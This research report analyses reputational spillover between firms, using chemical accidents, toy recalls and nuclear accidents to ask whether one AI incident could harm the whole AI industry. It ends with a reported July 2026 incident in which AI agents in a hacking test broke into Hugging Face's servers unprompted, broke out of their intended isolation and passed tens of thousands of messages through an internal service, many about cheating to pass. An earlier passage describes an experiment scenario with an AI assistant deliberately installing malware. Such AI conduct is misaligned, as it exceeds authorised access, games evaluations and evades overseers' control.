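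In the strictest version of the theory, outsiders judge an industry by its worst member. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies* (*Weak Links*), a study of European chlorine companies, calls such a reputation a "weak link" public good. A sea wall works the same way, because it lets water in at its lowest point. If AI's reputation works like this and only one of twenty developers is careless, the other nineteen gain little by becoming more careful and should help the careless one. But a reputation commons can be less extreme. If outsiders judge the industry by a rough average of its members, every developer's improvement helps a little.

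### When competitors gain instead

When a company's failure drives customers away, some move to its competitors and others stop using the product altogether. For example, five developers might each sell agents to 100 banks. If one developer's agent leaks data and 60 of its customers leave, 40 might switch to the other four developers and 20 might go back to human staff. But if the news also leads more than 10 per cent of the other developers' 400 existing customers to give up on agents, those developers will have fewer customers than before.

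If the developer that failed had only ten customers, and four of them switched to competitors, the competitors would be worse off as soon as 1 per cent of their own customers gave up. A failure at a small company is therefore more dangerous to its competitors than an equally publicized failure at a large one, because they can gain so few customers from it.

Brewers seem to have experienced both effects. *Banks' Reputation Commons* summarises a study in which a ban on alcohol in one state led to more breweries in neighbouring states, presumably because people could still buy beer across the border. When too many nearby states passed bans, the number of local breweries fell, because the bans threatened the legitimacy of the whole trade. The bans were political decisions, not failures by brewers, so the comparison with AI is loose. But it suggests that competitors can gain from trouble elsewhere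 in their industry at first, then lose as it spreads.

Whether a failure hurts or helps competitors depends largely on what it reveals about them. If an agent leaked data because its developer had left a key in a mobile app, another developer can show the bank that its own keys are safe, and may win the contract. If the fault lay in a model that a dozen developers use, the bank is right to worry about all of them. The effect also depends on how easily customers can do without the product. A bank that has kept its call centre can drop AI agents altogether.

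### Chemical accidents and share prices

Barnett and King looked for spillover in the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations in the United States, using 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future. If investors think an explosion at one plant will drive customers away from the whole industry or lead to stricter rules for it, shares in other chemical companies should fall.

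Barnett and King conducted an event study. For each company, they used the 254 days before an accident to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They then compared the shares' actual return over the five days after the accident with the return expected from the market's movements. The difference is called the abnormal return. If the market rose by 1 per cent and a company that usually follows it fell by 1 per cent, the company's abnormal return was minus 2 per cent.

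| Accident | Company that had the accident | Others in the same line of business |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of injuries (3.5), no deaths | −1.4% | −0.15% |
| The same, with an employee killed | −4.0% | −0.98% |

The spillover was small but rose steeply when somebody died. It also depended on how similar other companies were to the one that had the accident. The estimates imply that chemical companies with no plant in the affected line of business gained about 0.7 per cent after an average accident without deaths. Barnett and King do not discuss this figure, and it may have little to do with the accidents, but it would be consistent with investors moving money to companies that looked less exposed. Accidents at larger companies did less harm to others, as the example of the five developers would lead us to expect, although Barnett and King attribute this to large companies being better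 at public relations.

The Bhopal leak increased the damage that one chemical company's accident did to the share prices of others. The leak, at a Union Carbide plant, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King excluded it from their sample of 92 accidents because it was so extreme, and compared investors' reactions to ordinary accidents before and after it. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. In the five years after Bhopal, the drop was about 1.1 per cent. It became negligible after the industry set up a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, whose first elements appeared late in 1989.

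This supports a more specific version of Kvist's worry, that a catastrophe does part of its damage by making every later mishap more expensive for everybody. But the evidence from before Bhopal is thin, at only about 4 per cent of the observations. Something besides Responsible Care may also have changed around 1990. Barnett and King checked whether investors were forgetting Bhopal and found no significant sign of it.

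Studies of product recalls also tend to find spillover. Barnett and King cite research from 1985 in which a drug recall lowered the combined share price of 50 competitors by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

An event study uses changes in share prices over a few days to estimate what investors expect. A fall in price over those days may reflect profits that investors expect to be lost over the next ten years, so a short window doesn't mean that the harm is brief. But investors can be wrong, and the study doesn't check whether the profits were ever lost. The length of the window also matters, because some market reactions last longer than others. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* finds that when companies had chemical incidents, the extra volatility in their own shares lasted less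 than two days if vandals were responsible but almost four weeks if equipment had failed.

### The toy recalls of 2007

Sales figures are better evidence of what customers did. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (2009), Freedman, Kearney and Lederman studied American toy sales after a year of recalls, most of them over dangerous levels of lead. Factories in China had made almost all of the recalled toys. The 2009 paper reports 276 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007, up from 152 in 2006, but the version published in 2012 reports 212 for 2007.

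One study used monthly sales of toys for babies and young children from January 2005 to December 2007. When a manufacturer had recalled a toy, its Christmas sales of that type of toy were about 30 per cent lower. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing still sold about 25 per cent less than at Christmas 2005.

The recalls had a shared cause, which probably explains much of the spillover. Most toy companies manufactured in China, so lead in one company's paint made it reasonable to suspect another's. In a poll that October, 45 per cent of American adults said they would avoid toys from China, which would leave them few others to choose from, and 33 per cent said they would buy fewer toys because of the recalls.

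Manufacturers with recalls did not suffer extra losses on their other types of toys, and they sold more of those than companies with no recalls did. Freedman and colleagues suggest that shoppers may not have known which company made which toys, since companies often sell under several brands, or that large manufacturers may have had the means to repair their reputations and steer customers to other products. So the companies at fault had more opportunity to recover some of their losses than small competitors that had done nothing wrong.

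AI products have the same problem with names. The bank may not know which model its agent uses, or that another agent in the news uses the same one. It could drop a safe product while keeping one that shares the fault.

The 25 per cent figure is uncertain. Nobody knows exactly what toy sales would have been without the recalls, because toys go in and out of fashion and the American economy was weakening at the end of 2007. Freedman and colleagues point out that book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43 per cent between 2006 and 2007, so a general fall in spending is a poor explanation. But some parents may have bought video games because their children wanted them, not because they were worried about lead. The data also stop at the end of 2007, so they can't show whether shoppers came back.

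By contrast, Freedman and colleagues cite research that found plane crashes had little or no effect on demand for flights. People who need to cross a continent quickly have few alternatives to flying, while a parent can easily buy a book instead of a toy.

### Experiments on judgments of AI

People seem more likely to generalise from a machine's failure than from a person's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of care had been cut from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes.

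The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in two samples that read other stories, one nationally representative and one of people who worked or had trained in technology. Half a point is a modest difference. If you picked one participant from each group at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time.

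Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are much alike. When they told participants that the states' algorithms came from different contractors and had very little in common, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. Knowing more about AI made no significant difference, so teaching the public how AI works may not help much.

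These main experiments show that people expect more trouble after an algorithm's failure than after a person's. Because every participant read about a failure, the experiments don't show how much the story changed anyone's mind. Some participants may already have distrusted algorithms.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the missing comparison. Participants read about an office assistant that either downloaded software normally or deliberately installed malware to have an excuse for falling behind. The assistant was an AI for some participants and a human for others. Participants then rated, again from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave immorally.

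| Group that participants rated | After normal behaviour | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment, 720 people) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment, 684 people) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's wrongdoing harmed the reputation of both AI and human assistants, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In the second, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked people for their opinion of all AIs or all humans. One AI's wrongdoing still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general by more than a point, but one human's wrongdoing had no significant effect on their opinion of humanity.

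This is the clearest experimental evidence that the public may treat AI as a single group. The result is less damning than the title suggests, because even after reading about the sabotage, people thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally. The effect may also reflect how little experience people have with AI. One more bad example should hardly change their view of humans, whom they have known all their lives, but a single story can be a large part of what they know about AI. If that explains the effect, it may shrink as people get used to these systems.

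More recently, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* and again found that people generalised more widely from AI's errors than from human ones. But they attribute this to a different cause, people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. How a developer should respond to a failure depends on which explanation is right. A competitor should explain how its product differs if people think all AI is alike, but evidence of a successful repair might do more good if they think AI never learns.

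Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied 240 people who used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. If a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. So people carried over part of their opinion, good or bad, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Richardson and others in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. That is closer to a spillover between companies, and it is more informative than a reaction to a story because it concerns people's willingness to use a product after trying one.

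Stated attitudes are weak evidence of lost sales. In one of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, parents who read about an algorithm's failure were about one point less willing, on a seven-point scale, to apply for family benefits than parents who read about a person's failure, but none of them had to give up any money. A bank choosing a supplier has contracts, lawyers and several months to think, and might forget the story or investigate it. Manoli and colleagues did not test whether the effect they found lasted, and suggest a follow-up after weeks or months.

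### Who gets the blame when a person is involved

AI's reputation may suffer less when there is a person to blame. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged a technician who succeeded or failed at a job. Among the 219 told that the technician had used AI, failure lowered trust in the technician but had no significant effect on trust in the AI, though a sample this size could miss a small effect. Longoni and colleagues found something similar. When they told participants that a person would make the final decision in the second state, the expected likelihood of mistakes fell from 5.39 to 4.30, about the same as for a person working alone.

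This weakens the link between cyber misuse and damage to trust. When criminals use a product to attack a hospital, the public has an obvious culprit. These experiments tested only AI that made mistakes or did wrong by itself, which is closer to the bank's agent leaking its customers' details than to a thief using a coding agent. If newspapers report that a gang attacked forty hospitals, people may mostly blame the gang. They might react more like Manoli and colleagues' participants if the headline is that an AI hacked forty hospitals overnight while its operator slept.

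The evidence so far therefore gives more reason to worry about spillover from ordinary failures than from misuse.

### What a certificate does to spillover

A certificate could limit spillover by helping outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones. Longoni and colleagues' result with the different contractors suggests that this can work, since people stopped generalising once they believed the algorithms had little in common. But the participants read an explicit statement of this. Nobody in these experiments saw a certificate, and a logo on a website is easier to ignore.

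According to Barnett and King, a certificate can protect its holders in this way only if it is too costly for careless companies to get but worthwhile for careful ones, someone credible checks compliance, and outsiders can reward or punish companies individually. AIUC-1 meets these conditions fairly well where banks are concerned, but less well for cyber misuse, where a careless developer might pass with a filter and a downloaded report. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection among the problems of voluntary schemes. Here, that would mean the companies keenest to join are those that most need the other members' good reputation.

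A certificate can also cause one holder's failure to reduce trust in the others. Suppose the bank sees an 80 per cent chance that the certificate is strict, so that only 1 per cent of certified agents have a serious failure each year. It sees a 20 per cent chance that the certificate is lax and the figure is 10 per cent, the same as for uncertified agents. Overall, it expects 2.8 per cent of certified agents to fail each year. The bank has experience of only one certified agent, and that agent fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the certificate is lax rises from 20 to 71 per cent, and the bank now expects 7.4 per cent of the other certified agents to fail each year.

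The bank's opinion of uncertified agents hasn't changed. The other certified developers are still a better choice, but they have lost most of the advantage they paid for, because of a company they may never have heard of.

The bank would react differently if it knew about the certified agents that had not failed. Among 100 certified agents, it should expect one failure a year if the certificate is strict and about ten if it is lax. If failures are independent, a year with only one should make the bank more confident in the certificate. AIUC could protect its certificate holders from the first scandal by regularly publishing how many holders there are and how many have had serious incidents. This would help less if many of them use the same model, because one fault could then cause dozens of failures at once.

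Responsible Care offers some evidence from real companies. When another company had an accident, members were no better protected than non-members, so membership did not set them apart. That is unsurprising, because the programme had no outside certification at first. When a member had an accident, other members seemed to lose about 0.4 percentage points more than non-members, as one would expect if membership linked their reputations. But the margin of error was large enough that there may have been no such effect.

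However, members' accidents did less harm to other companies after the programme began. Before it, an accident at a member of the industry's main trade association cost other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member; afterwards, it cost them about 0.3 points less. Barnett and King think the reason was communication, whether or not the programme improved safety. Members opened their plants to visitors, explained the risks to local officials in advance, and helped each other respond quickly to accidents. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he didn't expect industry to be safe all the time. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* likewise reports that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern.

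For the bank's agent, the equivalent would be to tell buyers beforehand how often such agents fail and, after a leak, to publish the cause quickly enough for other developers to check for the same fault. AIUC-1's requirements on logs and failure plans could support this, but not if the records stay in an auditor's file that nobody outside the company can read.

Kvist worries about courts and voters, who don't read AIUC-1 certificates, so communication with banks may not reach them. After a scandal, a bank can keep buying from a careful developer, but voters can only vote for or against rules that would apply to every developer, careful or careless.

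## Did the Three Mile Island accident halt nuclear power in the United States?

The Three Mile Island accident contributed to the halt, but American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before it happened. They had more power stations than they needed, and borrowing was becoming very expensive. New safety rules after the accident made half-built reactors slower and costlier to finish. There is better evidence that Chernobyl and Fukushima set nuclear power back, though mainly in certain countries.

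### The claim as people make it for AI

Kvist has said that nuclear power's promise "died for a generation" after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and that AI could go the same way. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that a single large disaster involving AI, for instance in cybersecurity or biotechnology, could undermine public trust and stall innovation. It associates Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and says countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

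According to the full article in Just Security, a serious AI incident would turn the public against the technology, voters would support heavy regulation, and the regulation would stifle the industry. After Three Mile Island, public support for nuclear power did fall and the rules did get stricter, but people disagree about whether these changes stopped the construction of nuclear plants.

### The accident and its effects on health

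On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost cooling water because equipment failed and operators made mistakes. Part of the reactor core melted, and a small amount of radioactive gas escaped.

Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020) put the average extra dose for the roughly 2 million people around the plant at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) puts the highest dose anyone could have received outside the plant at about 83 millirem, roughly the dose from two mammograms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, concluded that the accident had injured nobody. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that later research had found no effect on cancer or infant mortality. The clean-up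 cost about $1 billion.

The alarm was out of proportion to the radiation dose. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened two weeks before the accident. The regulator recommended an evacuation because of wrong information about the radiation, then withdrew the advice. In March, President Carter was still calling for faster licensing of nuclear plants, but by April he was describing nuclear power as a last resort.

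The share of Americans who supported nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979. The polls were two years apart, so some of the fall may have come before the accident.

### Orders and cancellations

A New Jersey utility ordered the first commercial-scale American reactor in 1963, according to Brookings' *Three Strikes and Out?* (2016). The other dates in this timeline come mainly from Poberejsky and Gex and from Koomey and Hultman's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011).

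| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963 | First commercial-scale order |
| 1973 | Oil crisis. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered after this year |
| 1974 | NRC construction permits peak at 23, about twice the usual number |
| 1977 | Construction starts begin to fall worldwide |
| 1978 | Last American order for decades |
| 1979 | Accident at Three Mile Island, and the last construction permits until 2012 |
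| 1980–84 | Utilities cancel 32 reactors that they had started to build |
| 1985 | The undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island restarts |
| 2012 | The NRC approves two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia |

Hultman and Koomey, who study energy costs, argue that the industry was in serious trouble by the mid-1970s. In *Three Mile Island* (2013), they point out that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

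The main problem was that demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had planned for. It had grown by about 7 per cent a year since 1960, but after the oil crises of the 1970s it grew by about 3 per cent. A utility planning ten years ahead at the old rate would have expected demand to almost double. At the new rate, demand would rise by only about a third, so nearly two-thirds of the planned growth would have no buyers.

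Utilities aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year. By 1975 they had 35 per cent more, and the figure stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984. With that much spare capacity, few companies would have ordered another reactor even without the accident at Three Mile Island.

Interest rates then peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981, which was very bad for an industry that has to borrow for years before it sells any electricity. A 1978 law also made it easier for independent companies to sell power. In the markets that followed, investors had to bear the extra cost if a plant ran over budget, whereas previously a utility could usually pass it on to its customers.

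Poberejsky and Gex reply that the earlier cancellations were less serious. Before the accident, utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction. In the five years from 1980 they abandoned 32, some after spending a great deal of money on them. Of the 94 reactors under construction in March 1979, utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42.

That difference is real, but it might have appeared without an accident. A utility that has planned too many reactors first cancels those it hasn't started building, because that is cheap. It abandons a half-built reactor only when it no longer expects demand to recover, and high interest rates in the early 1980s made waiting unusually expensive.

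Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, but they cancelled some only after the accident, so not all of the cancellations are evidence of an earlier decline. The drop in new orders is better evidence, because utilities were already ordering very few reactors by 1978, the year before the accident.

### Safety rules, delay and cost

Nobody in this debate denies that the accident made reactors more expensive. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts how it led to more rules and stricter enforcement. The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed some reactors under construction, but they do not quantify this.

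In Koomey and Hultman's data, the quickest reactors begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build. The shortest construction time rose for reactors begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell. The reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 were probably too far along to modify easily when the accident happened in 1979, while later ones were less advanced and presumably easier to change. Koomey and Hultman call this only suggestive, since utilities with too much capacity also had reason to build slowly.

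Research suggests that regulation was one of several causes of rising nuclear costs. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites work by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, who concluded that licensing, delays and orders to modify existing designs contributed significantly to the increase. A regulator could add a requirement when a reactor was half finished, forcing the builder to tear out work it had already paid for. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics. Local opposition may therefore have raised costs, though states also differ in other ways.

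Nuclear plants also became more expensive and took longer to build in France, Germany and Britain, which had no such accident. In America, companies had begun building some reactors with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete, which almost guaranteed expensive changes.

Delay and interest rates multiply each other's effect on cost, so the accident's share of the extra cost can't be stated as a single percentage. Suppose a reactor costs $1 billion in materials and labour, paid in equal yearly amounts, and the utility borrows all of it. These invented figures show what the utility owes when the reactor opens.

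| Interest rate | Built in 5 years | Built in 10 years | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1.08 billion | $1.20 billion | $0.12 billion |
| 12% | $1.27 billion | $1.75 billion | $0.48 billion |

The same five-year delay costs four times as much at the higher interest rate. If new safety rules caused the delay and the central bank caused the high rate, avoiding either the delay or the high rate would have prevented most of the damage.

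Costs were still a problem when building resumed. The estimate for the two new reactors at Vogtle rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a similar pair in 2017. This seems to support Koomey and Hultman, because high costs outlasted the panic by decades. Poberejsky and Gex take the same costs as evidence for their own side, arguing that an industry loses its skills when it builds nothing for thirty years, so the accident is partly to blame for the cost of Vogtle. Both could be right, since the first pause may have had economic causes and then made later building more expensive.

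### How many reactors are missing?

Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today if the accident had not happened. They use a method called synthetic control, which combines other countries to represent a United States without the accident. They weight the countries so that the combination resembles the real United States before 1979, then treat the gap between the two after 1979 as the effect of the accident.

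| Year | Reactors in the United States | Reactors in the artificial America |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 |

The two columns agree well in 1980, but in 1970 the artificial America had 37 per cent fewer reactors. It grew much faster than the real one throughout the 1970s, so a gap would have opened after 1980 even if both had continued as before. Poberejsky and Gex also left out countries that the accident might have influenced, such as Belgium, Spain and Sweden, which stopped building too. This is a reasonable precaution, but it meant comparing America with countries that kept building, such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union. Those countries did not have America's spare capacity or its new power markets.

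The accident may well have prevented some reactors from being built, but an estimate of 200 looks far too high. The artificial America adds 83 reactors in the 1980s, when real utilities already had a third more capacity than they needed.

CNAS's figure of a 72 per cent worldwide decline has a similar weakness. It probably comes from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who built a database of reactors and nearly 75 nuclear accidents. In *Splitting Atoms* (2011), he studied 123 countries from 1965 to 2000 and found that major accidents substantially reduced the probability of building a reactor. Such studies usually compare the years before and after an accident, so any other change around 1979 that the model leaves out is counted as an effect of the accident.

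Csereklyei studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found practically no effect of Three Mile Island on reactor construction worldwide. She found a large effect in the United States, even after she controlled for interest rates and inflation, which counts somewhat against Koomey and Hultman's point about interest rates. But her model treats every year from 1979 to 2009 as affected by the accident. The United States started almost no reactors in that period, so any lasting cause that began around 1979, such as spare capacity or the 1978 law, would produce the same result.

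### What Chernobyl did

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was a far worse accident. It spread radioactive material over much of Europe, and in the following weeks the authorities evacuated about 115,000 people from the most contaminated areas.

Makarin and colleagues compared the growth in operating reactors in 34 countries before and after Chernobyl. The average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year afterwards, depending on which other factors they controlled for. In democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, the drop was between 0.7 and 1.2 a year. In other countries, it was at most 0.3.

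The timing of this drop is a problem for their explanation. A reactor takes about seven and a half years from the start of construction to commercial operation, so a fall in construction starts in 1986 would not slow growth in operating reactors until about 1993. Construction starts had been falling since 1977, so that growth would have slowed from about 1985 even without the Chernobyl accident. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the drop to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could take effect immediately, so they may explain part of the drop.

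Csereklyei avoids this problem because she counts construction starts. She found that Chernobyl had a clear negative effect and concluded that, without it, countries would have started 82 per cent more nuclear capacity a year. But she misread her own model, which uses logarithms. Her result implies that Chernobyl cut starts by 56 per cent, so without it they would have been 127 per cent higher. When she allowed for a general downward trend, the reduction shrank to 42 per cent.

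Even the corrected figures are rough, because most countries start no reactors in most years, and percentages mean little when the usual number is zero. Csereklyei also tried 30,504 combinations of how long each accident's effect might last in each country and kept those that fitted best, which makes an effect look more certain than it is.

The differences between countries are more informative than the average. The negative effect ended in China in 1995, India in 1999 and South Korea in 2005, but lasted until the end of the data in Belgium, Canada and Germany. Japan showed no negative effect. Distance from Chernobyl didn't explain the pattern. Asian countries with growing demand and little fuel of their own resumed building reactors, while several rich countries with slow growth did not.

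Italy is the best example of an accident changing a decision. A government committee approved a plan for several large new plants on 20 March 1986, five weeks before Chernobyl. In a referendum the following year, almost 80 per cent voted against nuclear power, and Italy closed all its plants. But *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) describes a programme that had suffered from poor planning and political intrigue for forty years, so the industry already had little support when the accident happened.

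Makarin and colleagues also found that, in the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies to members of Congress were associated with more votes against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before it. Newspapers with more fossil fuel advertising also began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than others. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against nuclear energy. These are correlations, and companies may have given money to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. If these groups did influence politicians and newspapers, though, an accident does more lasting damage to an industry that has organised opponents ready to use it.

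World nuclear capacity kept growing after 1986, but slowly. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 operating reactors in 1989 and 443 thirty years later.

### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. Two countries reacted so quickly that slow changes in costs or demand cannot explain their response.

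Germany decided in 2000 to give up nuclear power but later extended the lives of its reactors. Three days after the tsunami, the government cancelled the extensions. It closed seven of the country's 17 reactors for safety checks, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*. Within about three months, it had committed to closing all of them by 2022.

Within about a year of the Fukushima accident, Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors, which had supplied around 30 per cent of its electricity. By February 2024 only 12 were running again. Poberejsky and Gex cite research that attributes about 4,500 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 to the higher electricity prices that followed. United Nations scientists have found no harm to Fukushima residents' health from the radiation itself. In Germany, Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that closing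 reactors cost society three to eight billion euros a year, mostly because power stations burned more fossil fuel.

This is the strongest evidence for Kvist's view that one incident can hurt companies with no part in it. A German utility lost its reactors because a Japanese company's sea wall failed to stop a tsunami in March 2011, even though the utility had done nothing wrong and its reactors faced no tsunamis. But the German government was returning to a policy it had recently dropped, and elections were close. China reviewed the safety of its plants and kept building, and the United States changed little.

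Fuhrmann's findings help explain the difference. Accidents discourage reactor construction most in democracies and in countries without reactors. Countries that have already trained engineers and built power lines have more reason to continue. In *Nuclear Inertia* (2011), written six weeks after the tsunami, he warned that it might be premature to expect a collapse like the one after Chernobyl.

### Why aviation kept growing

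Many commercial aviation accidents have been deadlier than Three Mile Island, which killed nobody. Eight weeks after Three Mile Island, on 25 May 1979, an engine came off an American Airlines DC-10 during take-off from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. The American aviation authority grounded every DC-10 for about five weeks while investigators looked for the cause, which they traced to how mechanics had been removing the engines. The DC-10s then returned to service. Airlines around the world carried roughly 300 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019.

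Crashes barely affect demand for flights, probably because travellers have few alternatives. But a utility could replace nuclear power with coal without its customers noticing, because the electricity is just as useful.

Another explanation is psychological. Csereklyei describes research by Paul Slovic, who found that people see nuclear risks as dreadful and unknown. They consider them uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and likely to affect future generations. A plane crash is dreadful but familiar, and it is over in minutes. Most passengers have landed safely many times, whereas hardly anyone has personal experience of a reactor working properly.

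The DC-10 grounding suggests a third reason. The aviation authority could ground one type of aircraft, then find and fix the fault while the rest of the industry carried on, whereas after Three Mile Island the NRC stopped issuing construction permits for any design.

Aviation's history offers a check on these explanations. The airship *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, killing 36 people, and passenger airships never recovered. Aeroplanes were about to take over the Atlantic route anyway, so passengers lost little by giving airships up. Like American reactors in 1979, airships had a better or cheaper competitor when the accident happened. Alternatives and demand seem to explain whether an industry recovers better than the number of deaths does.

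### Where the comparison with AI holds

Like nuclear power, AI is new and frightening to many people, and it has opponents who could use a disaster to argue against it. In most other ways, it is more like aviation or unlike either.

The state of the market is the most important difference from 1979. CNAS compares AI today with nuclear power in the early 1970s, when the public was optimistic, but Three Mile Island happened after five years of weak demand. If companies still want more AI than developers can supply, an accident would probably slow AI's growth for a while. The damage could be much worse if developers had built more data centres than customers would pay for, because the accident would give investors who already wanted to stop a reason to do so.

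Every American reactor needed a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the agency could stop them all by not issuing permits. No American regulator has to approve a bank's AI customer service agent, so an alarmed government would first need a new law. But because a small number of developers supply the models for thousands of products, a law would affect most of the industry even if it applied only to them.

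Data centres are the part of AI most like a power station because they are large and expensive and need local permission. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* suggests that local opposition raised the cost of reactors. If so, it could also raise the cost of data centres.

Companies can adopt AI much faster than utilities could build reactors. A utility that cancelled a half-built reactor lost years of work, and building another would have taken most of a decade. The bank can switch off its agent in a day and switch it back on a few months later. A scandal could therefore reduce the use of AI within days, but the reduction need not last a generation. Kvist's comparison is weakest on this point, unless lawmakers respond to a short panic with permanent rules.

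People also use AI themselves. Someone who writes letters with a chatbot every day would notice if it were gone and, like a regular air passenger, can weigh a frightening headline against personal experience. The bank's customers, by contrast, never asked for an AI agent and might be happy to have a human answer the phone. An incident would probably do more damage to products that businesses use on other people than to products that people choose for themselves.

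If one country restricted AI, developers could move to another more easily than a utility can move a reactor. Even nuclear power, which depends on large, fixed plants, kept growing in Asia while it stalled in the West. Models that anyone can download would remain in use whatever a government decided. An accident would be unlikely to stop the technology, but it could still ruin the industry in the country that reacts, and that might be reason enough for American developers to worry.

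The last difference is how easily the harm can be traced to its source. Within two days of the Chernobyl explosion, Sweden had detected the radiation and traced it to the Soviet Union. A cyberattack may not reveal which AI model was used. Google's analysts, for instance, could not identify the model criminals had used to prepare the attack they uncovered. If investigators can't identify the product behind a large attack, governments can't restrict that product alone, as the aviation authority did with the DC-10, and may have to restrict everyone or no one.

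Tracing a fault is also useful before anything serious happens. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers asked for a warning to be sent to similar plants, but it never got through the bureaucracy.

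## Have AI incidents so far reduced the use of AI or brought rules on the whole industry?

AI incidents have not visibly reduced the use of AI, and nobody has shown that they reduced investment in it. They have led to lawsuits, including one that asks a court to stop five developers at once. Britain responded to a scandal over one chatbot by announcing duties for all chatbots. The most alarming incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, happened only in July, so slower effects may still appear.

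Kvist said that one incident can "chill" an industry. That could mean that customers leave, investors withdraw their money, the public loses trust, or courts and governments restrict companies that had nothing to do with the incident. These effects don't have to occur together; for example, people can distrust an industry for years and keep buying from it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

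On 8 July OpenAI began a test of hacking skill with tens of thousands of agents. Each had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave each other messages in an internal service for installing software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, many of them about how to pass by cheating.

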